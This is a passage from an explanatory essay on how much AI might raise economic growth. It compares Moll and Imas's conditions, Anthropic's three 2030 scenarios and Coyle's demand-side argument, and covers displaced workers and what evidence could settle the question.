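Moll and Imas say standard economic theory allows such growth, but only if five conditions hold. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and there must be enough buyers and investment. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and AI must automate research well enough to make technology advance explosively. Moll and Imas have bet that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their forecast, since they would still win if growth reached 12%.

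Anthropic published three scenarios in September 2026 instead of one forecast. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set out the assumptions and attach no probabilities to them:

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people do with AI or hand over to it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
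| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The first row shows the assumption about generality. Cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work, employ 62% of American workers. In the extreme scenario, AI affects about four-fifths of the work in these occupations. AI does no physical work in any of the scenarios.

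A multiplication like Acemoglu's shows how much generality contributes. Labour receives 60% of income, so the productivity gain is about 0.6 × the first row × the second × the third, with the third measured in logarithms (0.30, 0.45 and 0.80). This gives 0.7% for the modest scenario, 3.2% for the substantial one and 14.4% for the extreme one.

The extreme gain is therefore 20 times the modest one. AI affects 2.5 times as many tasks in the extreme scenario. The remaining factor of eight comes from people using AI three times as much on those tasks, and from a gain per use about 2.7 times as large.

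Research contributes little in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI, because physical tasks still hold research back and new ideas take decades to have their full effect. Korinek and colleagues say this is probably too low, because they left out some of the ways research and automation can speed each other up. The 15.4% figure could therefore also be too low if AI improves itself rapidly.

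### Where would displaced workers go?

If Amodei is right that AI is a general substitute for labour, the workers it displaces will have fewer jobs to move into than workers displaced by earlier machines did.

In Anthropic's scenarios, physical jobs remain open to workers who lose cognitive ones. By 2030 in the extreme scenario, employment in cognitive occupations has fallen by 21.5%, and pay in those occupations is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI. Pay in all other occupations is about 34% higher, because employers there want more workers than they can find.

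Moving from one group to the other is difficult. Korinek and colleagues found that, in normal times, only 19% of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job take one outside the cognitive occupations. Among managers and professionals, the share is 10%. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a simpler guide to the scenarios, suggests that coders and call-centre staff may have to become electricians and nurses. Nursing is an odd example, because the technical paper puts healthcare practitioners, including nurses, in the group that AI affects.

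Displaced workers could also move into new tasks. Earlier research that the scenarios draw on found that people gained about as many new tasks as they lost to automation between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as many over the next thirty years. The modest scenario assumes that this recent pattern continues. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, which might happen if AI could learn each new task as soon as it appeared.

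Workers as a group would then gain almost nothing from very fast growth. In the extreme scenario, their share of income falls from 60% to about 45%, while the economy becomes 32% larger than it would have been. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.6, their total pay hardly changes, and the extra output goes to owners of capital. If robots took over physical work too, even electricians would lose their advantage.

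Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed the model thought the occupations AI affects might grow rather than shrink. If AI makes software much cheaper, for example, firms may want so much more of it that they hire more programmers, as they did after earlier improvements in programming tools. That becomes less likely as AI takes over more of a programmer's job, because extra demand creates jobs only if some of the work still needs a person.

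### What do people want?

Most of these forecasts start with what AI can produce. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle objects that growth also depends on what people want. Printing changed the world, and a monk copying manuscripts in 1450 might have expected it to drive the economy from then on, but it now makes up 0.5% of British GDP. Electricity generation makes up about 2%.

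Successful technologies become cheap. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work for three hours to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth century, it took less than half a second of work. People now use far more light but spend only a small part of their income on it, which leaves more for other things.

This could slow economic growth because a product's contribution to growth is roughly its share of spending multiplied by its own growth rate. If AI services made up 40% of spending and grew by 50% a year, they would add 20 percentage points to growth. If they became so cheap that they made up only 5% of spending, the same growth rate would add 2.5 points. Moll and Imas likewise say that rapid growth requires continued high spending on whatever AI automates.

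Electricity makes up only 2% of GDP, but much of the other 98% depends on it, so its small share doesn't mean it contributed little to growth. AI's effect on growth depends on whether it can also supply the things people buy with the money it saves them. After electric light became cheap, people spent more on goods and services that still needed human labour. If AI could provide most of those too, spending would shift from one automated product to another, and growth could continue.

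Coyle expects value to shift towards human relationships, trust and handmade things. That would limit automation, because a machine can't supply something people want only if it comes from a person. Many would insist on a human nurse, for example, though few care whether a person or a machine sends their electricity bill. It's hard to predict how much people will pay for the human version.

### Which evidence would settle it?

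Forecasters who agree about what AI can do can still disagree about how soon it will change the economy. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the long chain of steps between new capabilities and their effects on society would remain even if AI began to improve itself. Moll and Imas think AI's capabilities are exploding, but expect less than half the growth that Amodei thinks possible.

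Forecasts also differ because of the supply of capital. When Korinek and colleagues kept everything about AI in the extreme scenario the same but changed how readily the economy can add machines and buildings, the GDP gain by 2030 ranged from 21% to 43%. In the model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of economically useful tasks. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, AI also handles about 30% of the economy's work, but growth is 15.4%.

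Forecasters may also be talking about different periods. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that Acemoglu was among more than 200 people who signed a letter in July urging policymakers to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". Signing it is consistent with an estimate of 0.66% over ten years, because a very large transformation can still take several decades.

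AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the range of forecasts to three questions that evidence could answer: whether AI's uneven abilities are temporary, how much institutions slow it down, and whether it can automate innovation. The following observations would help to answer them:

| What to watch | If AI is like electricity or the computer | If AI substitutes for labour in general |
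|---|---|---|
| Share of all work involving AI | Rises slowly as firms reorganise | Rises quickly in most occupations |
| New kinds of task | People do most of them | AI does most of them almost at once |
| Displaced office workers | Many find new kinds of office work | Many have to move to physical jobs, or stay unemployed |
| Research that needs experiments | Lags well behind mathematics and computing | Speeds up too, as machines run the experiments |
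| Labour's share of income | Stays close to 60% | Falls several points within a few years |

The first of these should give the earliest warning. Korinek and colleagues' starting figures imply that people were using AI for about 1.4% of the economy's work in mid-2026. That share would have to double about every 28 months to reach the modest scenario's 4% by the start of 2030. It would have to double about every 14 months in the substantial scenario, and about every nine or ten months in the extreme one.

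Growth figures will take longer to distinguish the views, because almost all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027. They could also mislead, since a boom in building data centres would raise GDP even if the AI running in them did little useful work. Counting new kinds of task is harder, but it tests the claim about generality more directly. If firms keep inventing work that only people can do, AI is behaving like earlier technologies, however fast the economy grows.
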